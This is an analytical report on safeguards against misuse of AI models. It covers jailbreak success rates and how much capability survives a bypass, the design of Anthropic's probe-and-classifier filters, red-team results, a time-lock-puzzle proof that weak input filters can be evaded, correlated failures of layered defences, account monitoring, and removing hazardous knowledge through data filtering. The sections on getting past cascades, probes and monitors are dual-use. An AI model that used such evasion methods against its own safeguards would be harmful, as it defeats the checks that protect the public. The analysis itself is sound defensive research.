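Many early papers counted a bypass as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and found that most of the 37 methods they tested produced poor answers. To separate the model's ability from its willingness to answer, they tried the methods on a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless questions. In both cases, the methods that best overcame refusals tended to lower the scores. But an attacker who picked the best method for each request would have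 scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three refusal-trained models tested.

Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, whose answers they could check, and then tried eight bypass methods. The most damaging method cut maths accuracy by 92%, while others barely reduced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they tested with its own safety training, lost up to 26% in accuracy. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

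In January 2026, developers still had reason to hope that bypassing a filter would make a model's answers much worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 with two methods of a kind that had evaded Anthropic's earlier filters. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other, relative drops of 56% and 34%. Given the difference between the two, Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduce the score less.

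### Stronger models lose less

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic reported testing 28 bypass methods on five benchmarks and five Claude models. For each method, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also tune the prompt. They did the same for the baseline. The average tax, meaning the loss in performance relative to the baseline, was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

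| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: baseline, bypassed | Tax | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort: baseline, bypassed | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP (biology) | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions) | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
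| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. Without that benchmark, its average tax would be 3.5%. Even with its filter bypassed, Opus 4.6 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 running without a bypass on all five benchmarks.

Stronger models seem to lose less mainly because they are better at working out what a distorted request means. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that success at recovering the original question correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). This may also help explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from size. Some of their methods reworded the text around a question, and if rewording loses or confuses a detail, a better model can't always restore it.

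The tax also varies by task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering raised baseline scores by about 25 points, and 12.0% on the WMDP biology questions, where reasoning added only 1 point. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because there are only five benchmarks and they differ in other ways too.

An average over 28 methods can mislead, however, because current filters stop most of them. The strongest method reduced the capability of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. It evaded Anthropic's deployed filter on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on which of three Claude models received them. The next-best method reached 84% on two of those models but reduced capability by 10–14%, and some others evaded the filter fairly often but reduced capability by about a third. Attackers can choose their method, so the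 2% is a better guide to the risk than the 7.7% average. Refining the strongest method against the filter did not make the answers worse either. Across 135 variants, Zhu and colleagues found no correlation between how well a variant evaded the filter and how much it reduced capability.

### Long tasks may cost more

Small losses compound over many steps. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, a tax of 2% on every step would cut the completion rate from 36% to 24%, and a tax of 7.7% would cut it to 7%.

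Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this sort with a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, which worked as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. It scored an average of 58.6% without a bypass. Nine bypass methods lowered that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%, with losses ranging from under 2% to 76%. On the single-question benchmarks, Opus 4.6 lost 8–15%.

The 40% is a poor estimate of how much capability a skilled attacker would lose. The method that did best on single questions did badly here, but Zhu and colleagues think it interfered with the task's instructions. An attacker could probably fix that, which might make the loss smaller. The loss might also be larger, because with five of the other methods, a deployed monitor would still flag roughly a quarter to three quarters of the agent's steps, and hiding those too might reduce capability further.

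By contrast, *AgentHarm* (2024), an older benchmark, tested agents on 110 openly malicious tasks and reported that simple bypass methods left their capabilities intact. But it measured whether models refused, and overcoming a refusal may distort the task less than hiding a long task from a filter does.

### Did anyone measure evasion and answer quality on the same request?

Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on the 25 harmful prompts, but they measured answer quality only on harmless multiple-choice questions. They say they assume that the loss in quality carries over to the harmful prompts.

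The difference matters most for moderately effective methods. Suppose a method evades the filter on 60% of requests and preserves a good answer on 70%. The attacker gets a good answer on 60% of attempts if these successes overlap as much as possible, but on only 30% if they overlap as little as possible. The strongest method scores near 100% on both evasion and answer quality, which leaves little room for such a gap, but only if harmless questions are a fair stand-in for harmful ones.

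These tests may overstate how well the capability survives a real bypass. A multiple-choice question needs only a letter as its answer, whereas a harmful request may need pages of instructions that an exchange classifier can read. In half of the ten prompting approaches, the researchers sent the answer choices in plain text, and the filter might block an attacker who did the same with a harmful question. They also counted any exchange the filter didn't block as evasion, so a refusal or a useless reply could count as a success.

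Two other Anthropic studies measured both on the same harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited outsiders to try to get ten questions about weapons past the filters guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An answer counted only if it contained at least half as much of the expected detail as a helpful-only model's answer. None of the 113 submissions succeeded on all ten questions.

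Cunningham and colleagues later applied the same standard to eight questions. Four methods got answers to all eight past an older filter design, and one got them past an exchange classifier. None succeeded in the same kind of test against the newer production system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5.

So a real bypass has preserved at least half the detail on requests that the filter should have stopped. But the standard is coarse, because a method passes whether it keeps 55% of the detail or all of it. It also measures detail more than correctness. Sharma and colleagues thought that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than their scores implied, partly because long answers gained points through sheer volume.

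A better test would send the same harmful requests to the same model twice, once with the filter off and once with the filter on, using the best available bypass. Graders would check both sets of answers for correctness. Nikolić and colleagues suggest cybersecurity for this because evaluators can check the results reliably. Anthropic already has a test like this, which checks whether Firefox exploits work.

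### When does a filter-off test overstate the danger?

A filter-off test gives a close upper estimate of what a bypass can yield when the request reaches the model nearly unchanged. This happens when the filter misses a plain request, someone steals a vetted user's account, or the surrounding software has a fault. During the trial by Sharma and colleagues, for example, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. None of these failures necessarily makes the answer worse. The strongest deliberate bypass also comes close to the filter-off result when the model is capable and the user asks a single question.

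A filter-off test overstates what an attacker would get from a weaker model, and probably from long tasks. It can also overstate the danger when attackers change what they are asking for. Sharma and colleagues gave a random sample of prompts from their trial to a helpful-only model with no filter, and only about 16% produced an answer that met the half-detail standard. They think this was because participants had reworded the questions so much that the meaning changed. The sample included failed attempts, so the result doesn't measure how much capability is lost in a successful bypass. But a filter-off test with the original questions would have made these attempts look far more dangerous than they were.

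In the same experiment, the refusal-trained model, also without a filter, gave a sufficiently detailed answer to about 14% of the prompts, so its training prevented only about one in eight of the answers that the helpful-only model gave. It would probably have refused more often if the questions had been asked plainly. If a bypass both evades the filter and weakens the model's refusals, a filter-off test of the deployed model will understate the danger. Testing a helpful-only model with its filter off gives a safer upper estimate.

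When flagged requests go to a weaker fallback model, the tax also affects whether a bypass helps the attacker. It helps only if m × (1 − tax) is greater than f, where m is the stronger model's rate of useful answers and f is the fallback model's. On CyberGym, where Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by less than six points, a 7% tax would remove the advantage. On the Firefox test, even a 40% tax would leave the attacker with a 53% success rate, far above the fallback model's. These taxes are illustrative, since Zhu and colleagues tested neither Mythos 5 nor these tasks.

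### A theoretical limit on filtering

A developer might hope to build a filter that no bypass can get through. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no input filter much weaker than the model can do this. Their co-authors include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The main theorem rests on these assumptions:

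- The filter uses much less computation than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need safeguards.
- The filter can't see the model's internal workings, although its designers can test the model freely while training the filter.
- Harmless users send a wide variety of prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
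- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation.

Suppose opening a puzzle takes t steps, and the filter can perform far fewer than t while the model can perform more. A harmful request locked in this way is readable to the model but not to the filter. Ball and colleagues prove that such prompts can also be made to look like ordinary ones. For any filter within the computing limit:

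|chance of blocking a disguised prompt − chance of blocking an ordinary prompt| ≤ ε

Here ε is very small, so a filter that blocks 0.1% of ordinary prompts can block hardly more than 0.1% of the disguised ones. To block most disguised prompts, it would have to block most ordinary prompts too.

The theorem establishes that models with this weakness exist, not that every model has it. The proof constructs a model that looks for hidden requests and follows them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have later led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. That is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about Claude or GPT. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore goes further than the theorem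 in saying the result holds for any filter-based system.

A second theorem covers filters that read the prompt and the answer together, even if they use more computation than the model. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. Neither the filter nor the model has direct access to that measure. The theorem is a better fit for answers whose harm appears only in their consequences, such as a subtly discriminatory business plan, than for a working exploit, which a filter may be able to recognise.

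Neither theorem measures how good a real model's answers would be after a bypass. There is no jailbreak tax in the first proof, but only because Ball and colleagues designed the model to recover the hidden request exactly. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues give the underlying concern some practical support, since stronger models recovered distorted requests that weaker ones could not, and filters usually run on weaker models. But Fable's filter includes a probe that reads the model's own activations, so it doesn't meet the second assumption. The main theorem leaves open whether such a filter can succeed.

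## Which other safeguards still act, and do they fail together with the filter?

When an input filter misses a dangerous request, the model can still refuse it, another classifier can stop the answer, and the provider can close the user's account. Each of these layers has information the input filter lacked. But the requests that get past the filter may be the ones the model is most willing to answer. In that case, the layers together protect much less than one would expect from their separate failure rates.

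### What information do the other layers have?

An input filter judges a request before the model has answered it. The model can use the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. Anthropic's reviewers considered Mythos 5's use of this context its clearest strength. In a simulated conversation about an influence campaign, it refused later requests because of what the earlier ones amounted to together. The reviewers also found that it sometimes gave more technical detail than necessary early on, before the user's intentions were clear.

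Better refusal training still helps if the filter fails. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also harder to jailbreak over longer tasks.

A classifier that reads the answer can detect harmful content that wasn't apparent from the request. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) used one that reads only the answer, so that wording that misled the input filter would not directly reach the second check. A developer can also run an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. It is more exposed to the same misleading wording, but it can recognise a harmful answer that looks harmless without the question.

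A probe reads the activations of the model that is answering. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, activations can show that a model represents a request as harmful before it has written a response. Probes need very little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model doing the same job. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) puts the fraction at about a millionth.

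Account monitoring adds the user's other conversations.

### How does Constitutional Classifiers++ work?

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Fable's cyber filter follows the same design. The published version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it handles each exchange as follows:

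1. The model reads the request and starts to write. It produces a new set of activations for every token.
2. A linear probe turns those activations into a score, z = w·a + b. Here a is the list of activations, w holds a learned weight for each of them, and b is a constant. A higher score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful.
3. The system keeps a running average of the scores, so that one odd word doesn't set it off.
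4. If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.
5. The system combines the two scores (0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier) and stops the answer if the result is too high.

Each label in the probe's training data applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can open with several harmless sentences. A probe trained in the ordinary way would learn to associate such openings with harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most of the weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm.

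The system needs little compute because it screens everything with the probe and very little with the classifier. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When Anthropic ran the full system on a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of it. The system ultimately refused 0.05% of requests, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%.

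Anthropic's original 2025 system increased computation by 23.7% and refused 0.38% of traffic. The new one increases computation by about 1%. While developing it, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, starting with a rebuilt version of the old system. They paid testers to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

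| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 100,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

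The saving in compute is clear, but the last design's gain in robustness is not. Testers found one vulnerability in it in 198,000 queries. At the two-classifier design's rate, they would have found about 1.7 on average, so the result isn't real evidence of improvement. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is somewhat better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the guarded model between rounds, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

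#### How well has it held up?

In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paid testers hadn't found one for the two-classifier design either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. By May 2026, Zhu and colleagues had a method that got past Anthropic's deployed filter on nearly all of a small set of harmful biology prompts.

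The cyber version for Fable 5 had a mixed record at its launch in June. In about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, participants in a public competition found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a specific task. But they couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI found a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, took five days to adapt an existing attack to the launch version, then used it to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

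AISI warned against treating the times it reported as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks and was still working on the attack. But the results suggest that the filter protects long tasks better than single answers. Anthropic said only that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised quick repairs after that.

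Anthropic had to make such a repair within weeks, after the jailbreak that led to export controls. It then drafted a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. In September, it reported no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1, which is a narrower claim than finding no universal jailbreak. It also kept a wider safety margin around dangerous topics while it worked to make the classifiers more robust. The January result is therefore best read as a measure of how much work a bypass took at the time.

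### Why can't the second stage catch what the first one misses?

In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks everything and a more expensive second stage checks only what the first one flags. Suppose the first stage flags a share s of harmful exchanges and the second stage blocks a share t of those:

share of harmful exchanges blocked = s × t

A two-stage cascade can't block a larger share of harmful exchanges than its first stage flags, because the second stage receives only flagged exchanges. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 90% of those, the cascade blocks 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise that to 95%.

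Now suppose both stages check every exchange and either can block it. A harmful exchange gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.5% of harmful exchanges get through (5% × 10%), compared with 14.5% for the cascade.

Developers still choose cascades because a cascade refuses a harmless request only if both stages make a mistake. If the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ could block by itself at the threshold it uses for escalation, the system would refuse at least 5.5% of traffic, over 100 times as much as it does. To avoid that, Anthropic would have to make the probe less sensitive, and the probe would then miss more attacks. A fair comparison of cascades and independent blocks therefore has to hold the rate of false refusals constant, which narrows the advantage of independent blocks.

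A developer can also set the first stage's threshold low enough that it rarely misses an attack. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the two-classifier design, whose first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second and flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. This works as long as new attacks resemble the ones tested. In the final system, the probe also keeps scoring while the model writes, so it can flag an answer halfway through even if it missed the request. The second stage can't catch an exchange that the probe scores as harmless from beginning to end.

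Google DeepMind's system for Gemini applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It passes requests that score below the lower threshold, immediately flags those above the upper one, and has a language model decide the rest. Kramár and colleagues found that this made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, while using the language model on only about 8% of requests. But the language model never checks an attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold.

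Such attacks are plausible because probes can fail on material that differs from their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. New probe designs and more varied training data helped, but didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A cascade counts as one layer of protection against a bypass, however many stages it has. An attacker who gets past Fable's probe also avoids the classifier behind it. The same can happen with OpenAI's two-tier monitor for Astra if its fast classifier fails to recognise that a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity. The model's refusals are a separate layer, because they can stop a request that the filter never flagged.

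### When do miss rates multiply?

Developers can be tempted to multiply the failure rates of separate layers. If a filter passes 10% of dangerous requests and the model answers 12.5% of them, it seems to follow that 1.25% get through both. The correct formula is:

share that gets through both = share that passes the filter × share of *those* that the model answers

The model answers 12.5% of all requests. It answers the same share of requests that pass the filter only if the two are independent, meaning that passing the filter makes an answer neither more nor less likely.

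In the earlier example, 160 useful answers are possible for capability A, of which 16 get through with only the filter and 20 with only the refusals. If the two safeguards fail independently, 12.5% (20 of 160) of the 16 answers that pass the filter also get past the refusals, which leaves 2 useful answers.

But the two rates allow any number from 0 to 16. If the model refuses everything that the filter misses, no useful answers get through. If all 16 requests that pass the filter are among the 20 that the model answers, all 16 get through, and the refusals add nothing to the filter. In general, if N useful answers are possible, the filter alone passes F and the model alone gives M, the number that gets through both, X, has these limits:

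max(0, F + M − N) ≤ X ≤ min(F, M)

With N = 160, F = 16 and M = 20, the limits are 0 and 16. A developer who reports only the two separate rates could therefore understate the number of useful answers by a factor of eight.

#### Dependence without any link between the layers

Two layers can work completely separately and still fail together, because some requests are harder for both. Suppose 140 of the 160 requests are blatant, and for each of these the filter has a 2% chance of passing it and the model has a 2% chance of answering it. For the other 20, which are ambiguous, the chances are 66% and 86%. Assume that the two layers make their mistakes independently on any single request.

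The averages are the same as before. The filter passes 2.8 blatant requests and 13.2 ambiguous ones, or 16 in total, and the model alone answers 2.8 and 17.2, or 20 in total. But the expected number that get through both is 140 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.66 × 0.86, or about 11.4, which is nearly six times the prediction of 2.

If p is a request's chance of passing the filter and q its chance of getting an answer from the model, then:

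average of p × q = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q

The covariance is positive when the requests most likely to get past the filter are also the ones the model is most likely to answer. Multiplying the two averages then underestimates how often both safeguards fail. The covariance is negative when the filter is strict about the requests the model tends to answer. A developer could aim for this by training the filter on requests that the model answered but should have refused.

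#### Measuring it

The four-way test reveals the dependence because it includes a count with both safeguards on. An evaluator can compare that count with what independence predicts:

dependence ratio = (both on × both off) ÷ (filter only × refusals only)

For capability A, the ratio is 2 × 160 ÷ (16 × 20) = 1, which means the two safeguards' failures show no dependence on average. If 8 useful answers had got through both safeguards, the ratio would have been 4. The highest possible ratio with these counts is 8.

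Small counts make the ratio imprecise. If the safeguards in this example were independent, five or more useful answers would still get through nearly 5% of the time, so an evaluator who saw four couldn't confidently rule out independence. Seeing none wouldn't show that the layers covered each other's gaps either, because independent safeguards would produce that result about one time in nine. Detecting moderate dependence would take many more than 200 requests, or more of the ambiguous ones.

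### What makes layers fail together?

Safeguards can fail together when they share training data. If the examples leave out a type of attack, every classifier that learns from them may miss it. Anthropic generates its training examples from a written constitution, so both stages of the cascade could miss a danger that the constitution doesn't mention. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, the probe also learned from another classifier's labels, so it could have picked up that classifier's mistakes.

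Even so, the probe and the separate classifier made fairly different errors. Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests with a probe and two classifiers of different sizes. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining the two classifiers did. All three were trained on similar data, so the difference probably arises because the classifiers process text while the probe processes the guarded model's activations.

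This is good evidence that the type of layer matters as well as the number. But the test used old attacks that weren't written to get past a probe. McKenzie and colleagues cite other researchers' work showing that attackers can evade activation monitoring.

By the same reasoning, probes and refusals may fail together, because both depend on how the guarded model represents a request. If the model doesn't recognise a request as dangerous, it is unlikely to refuse, and its activations may give the probe little to detect. *Prompted to Discriminate* raises the possibility that when a probe works by first prompting the model to classify a request, the prompt merely draws on the model's existing safety training. A probe should be most useful when the model recognises the danger but a jailbreak makes it comply anyway. None of these studies measured how often the probe and the refusals miss the same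 requests, so they give developers no grounds to assume that the two fail independently.

Safeguards can also fail together because of a fault in the software around them. A fault that sends traffic around the filter, for example, might also leave out the safety instructions in the system prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that faults in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers worked properly.

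A request written to defeat both layers makes them fail together, as a shared blind spot would. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that passes the filter and gets the model to comply with most requests. For requests in that wording, the filter and the model each fail close to 100% of the time, so they nearly always fail together. The average failure rates from an earlier test, in which nobody used the wording, no longer apply.

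### What does safety engineering say about layers?

Engineers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that the layers together can prevent harm even if one of them fails. A popular illustration is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes, where an accident happens only when the holes line up.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection gained by combining safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail once in ten billion times. If they always fail at the same time, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard. They conclude that a safeguard with different weaknesses from the others is often worth more than one that fails less often by itself.

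Engineers call a single event that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all of the backup generators, including ones that were there in case others failed. A simple model assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables every layer. For n layers that each fail with probability p:

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

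If each layer fails 10% of the time and a fifth of those failures have a shared cause, two layers fail together 2.6% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. A third layer lowers this only to 2.05%, and adding more layers of the same sort could never bring it below 2%. To get below that, the developer would have to reduce the shared cause, for example by adding a layer that reads something different.

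#### Where an attacker breaks the analogy

Engineers can often estimate p and β from past failures when the causes are storms or worn parts. This is harder with attackers, because they look for weak points rather than picking at random from the 160 requests in the example. Once they find a request that gets through both layers, they can reuse it and share it, so a low average failure rate may not mean the risk is low.

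An attacker can also tailor the attack to the defence. McKenzie and colleagues found that an attack built for layered pipelines could defeat a pipeline that had stopped every standard attack they tried on the same harmful requests, although they tested an open-source pipeline, not a commercial product. Testing several layers only with attacks written for a single layer can therefore make them look far stronger than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that attackers still succeed at a high rate, even though developers have made systems harder to attack.

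Layered safeguards can still help against an intelligent attacker, mostly by making an attack take more work. An attack has to get past all the layers at once, and a change that helps a request pass the filter may make the model misunderstand it, especially if the model is weaker. AISI's tests of Fable are consistent with this, since getting single answers took hours and even partial success on long tasks took days longer. For a developer, the number of expert hours needed to get past all the layers is probably a better measure than the layers' failure rates multiplied together.

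The provider can also adapt to an attack by retraining its classifiers or closing the attacker's account, but only if it notices the attack.

### What can account monitoring add?

Account monitoring reduces the number of attempts an attacker gets. If 1.25% of requests get through both the filter and the refusals, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 72% chance of at least one useful answer. If the provider closes the account after five failures, the chance falls to about 6%. With the filter bypassed and only the refusals left, the chance under the same five-failure limit would be 49%, so early closure protects much less once the filter has failed. The attacker could also regain the original 100 attempts by opening 20 accounts, unless the provider checks identities or links the accounts.

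Monitoring is most useful against harms that take a lot of help from the model to carry out, because the provider has time to look at the whole pattern of queries. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected people seeking help with biological and chemical weapons to need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months.

Monitoring may also be the only layer that can deal with some kinds of misuse. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that users can spread a harmful project over many requests that each look innocuous. They propose "stateful" defences, which keep a record of a user's past requests and answers and block the user once enough evidence of misuse accumulates. They consider the approach promising, but it depends on whether the provider can recognise the same user over time.

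Monitoring can fail along with the filter, depending on where its evidence comes from. In the simplest design, the provider counts how often the filter has blocked an account. An attacker who bypasses the filter produces no blocks to count, so the same bypass defeats the monitoring. Counting the model's own refusals would help, except when a successful jailbreak suppresses them too.

A provider can avoid this by checking conversations again with a different detector. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers after the conversation to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones missed. The later classifiers can take longer and use more computing power because no user is waiting. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic also sorts cyber requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Monitoring a request without blocking it gives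 the company evidence about an account and doesn't interrupt legitimate security work.

OpenAI gives its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk, and can also apply the stricter refusal boundary to their accounts. Both measures depend on identifying those users first. If OpenAI does so mainly from filter blocks, a user whose bypass worked on the first attempt would look like an ordinary customer and keep the ordinary refusal boundary. A filter-off test could check this if the evaluator left account monitoring on and recorded how many useful answers the user got before the provider acted.

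## Can the capability be removed so that nothing depends on the filter?

Developers can remove some narrow factual knowledge by leaving it out of the training data. Small models trained this way still lack most of that knowledge even after substantial further training on the subject. But the published tests cover models far smaller than the leading ones, and the method probably won't work for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

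Filters and refusals block access to a capability that the model still has. In the formula e × c × q × o, filters lower e or o, and refusal training lowers c. Removing the capability lowers q, the chance that an answer is correct and useful. If every filter and refusal fails, e, c and o all rise to 1 and the user's chance of a useful answer is q, so only a model that lacks the capability is still safe.

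A low test score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs. The method cut a small model's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered its general knowledge score by less than a point. The method didn't change the weights, so the knowledge was still in them.

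To test whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden, researchers train the model further on the removed subject. Hidden knowledge tends to come back quickly, whereas a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the beginning. Most users of a closed model can't retrain it, but a quick recovery suggests that a future bypass might also bring the knowledge out.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

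In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on data with and without text related to biological threats. To choose what to remove, they had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject, which gave them a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to about 8% of the main dataset.

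The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but when the test set included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues therefore compared two filters. The strong filter deleted everything the blocklist flagged. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage, which contained more scientific text, a second classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them.

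Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The hazardous-biology scores below come from two versions of WMDP. In the multiple-choice version, the model gets all four options together, and O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the harder version, the model rates each answer separately, so they left out questions that require comparing the options.

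| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of that may be test-taking skill. Filtering barely changed general knowledge. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

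The filtered models were also slow to relearn the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on papers about it for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and report that the filtered models withstood this further training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when they relate to the unwanted subject. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text alone quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. That text can't have taught the circuit-broken models about biological threats, so they must have had the knowledge all along.

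The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble, even though they are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

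### What if the user supplies the missing information?

A model can use a fact given in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. A chatbot that can search the web could find many such passages by itself.

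Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the passage. But circuit breaking withholds an ability without removing it, so the developer again relies on a safeguard that can fail. No combination of defences held up when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the passage. An ordinary user of a closed model could supply the passage but not train the model, so combining filtering with circuit breaking may still be worthwhile for closed models.

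Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to find or that only specialists would recognise as useful, and does little against facts that are easy to look up. However, each of the 1,000 test questions comes with a short abstract containing the answer, so the model has very little to do. A real project would take many documents, some of them contradictory, and the test doesn't measure whether a model with no background in the subject could use them well.

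### Do small models tell us anything about frontier ones?

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was weak, scoring 43% on hazardous biology, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.9% on WMDP's biology questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering training data can prevent a small gain in a weak model's hazardous knowledge, but not whether it can limit a strong model's.

Two studies suggest that filtering gets more effective as models grow. In one of them, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine, which stood in for a dangerous subject because it is harmless. They compared deleting whole documents from the training data with deleting only the medical words and phrases. At the largest size, the model trained without those words and phrases predicted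 medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

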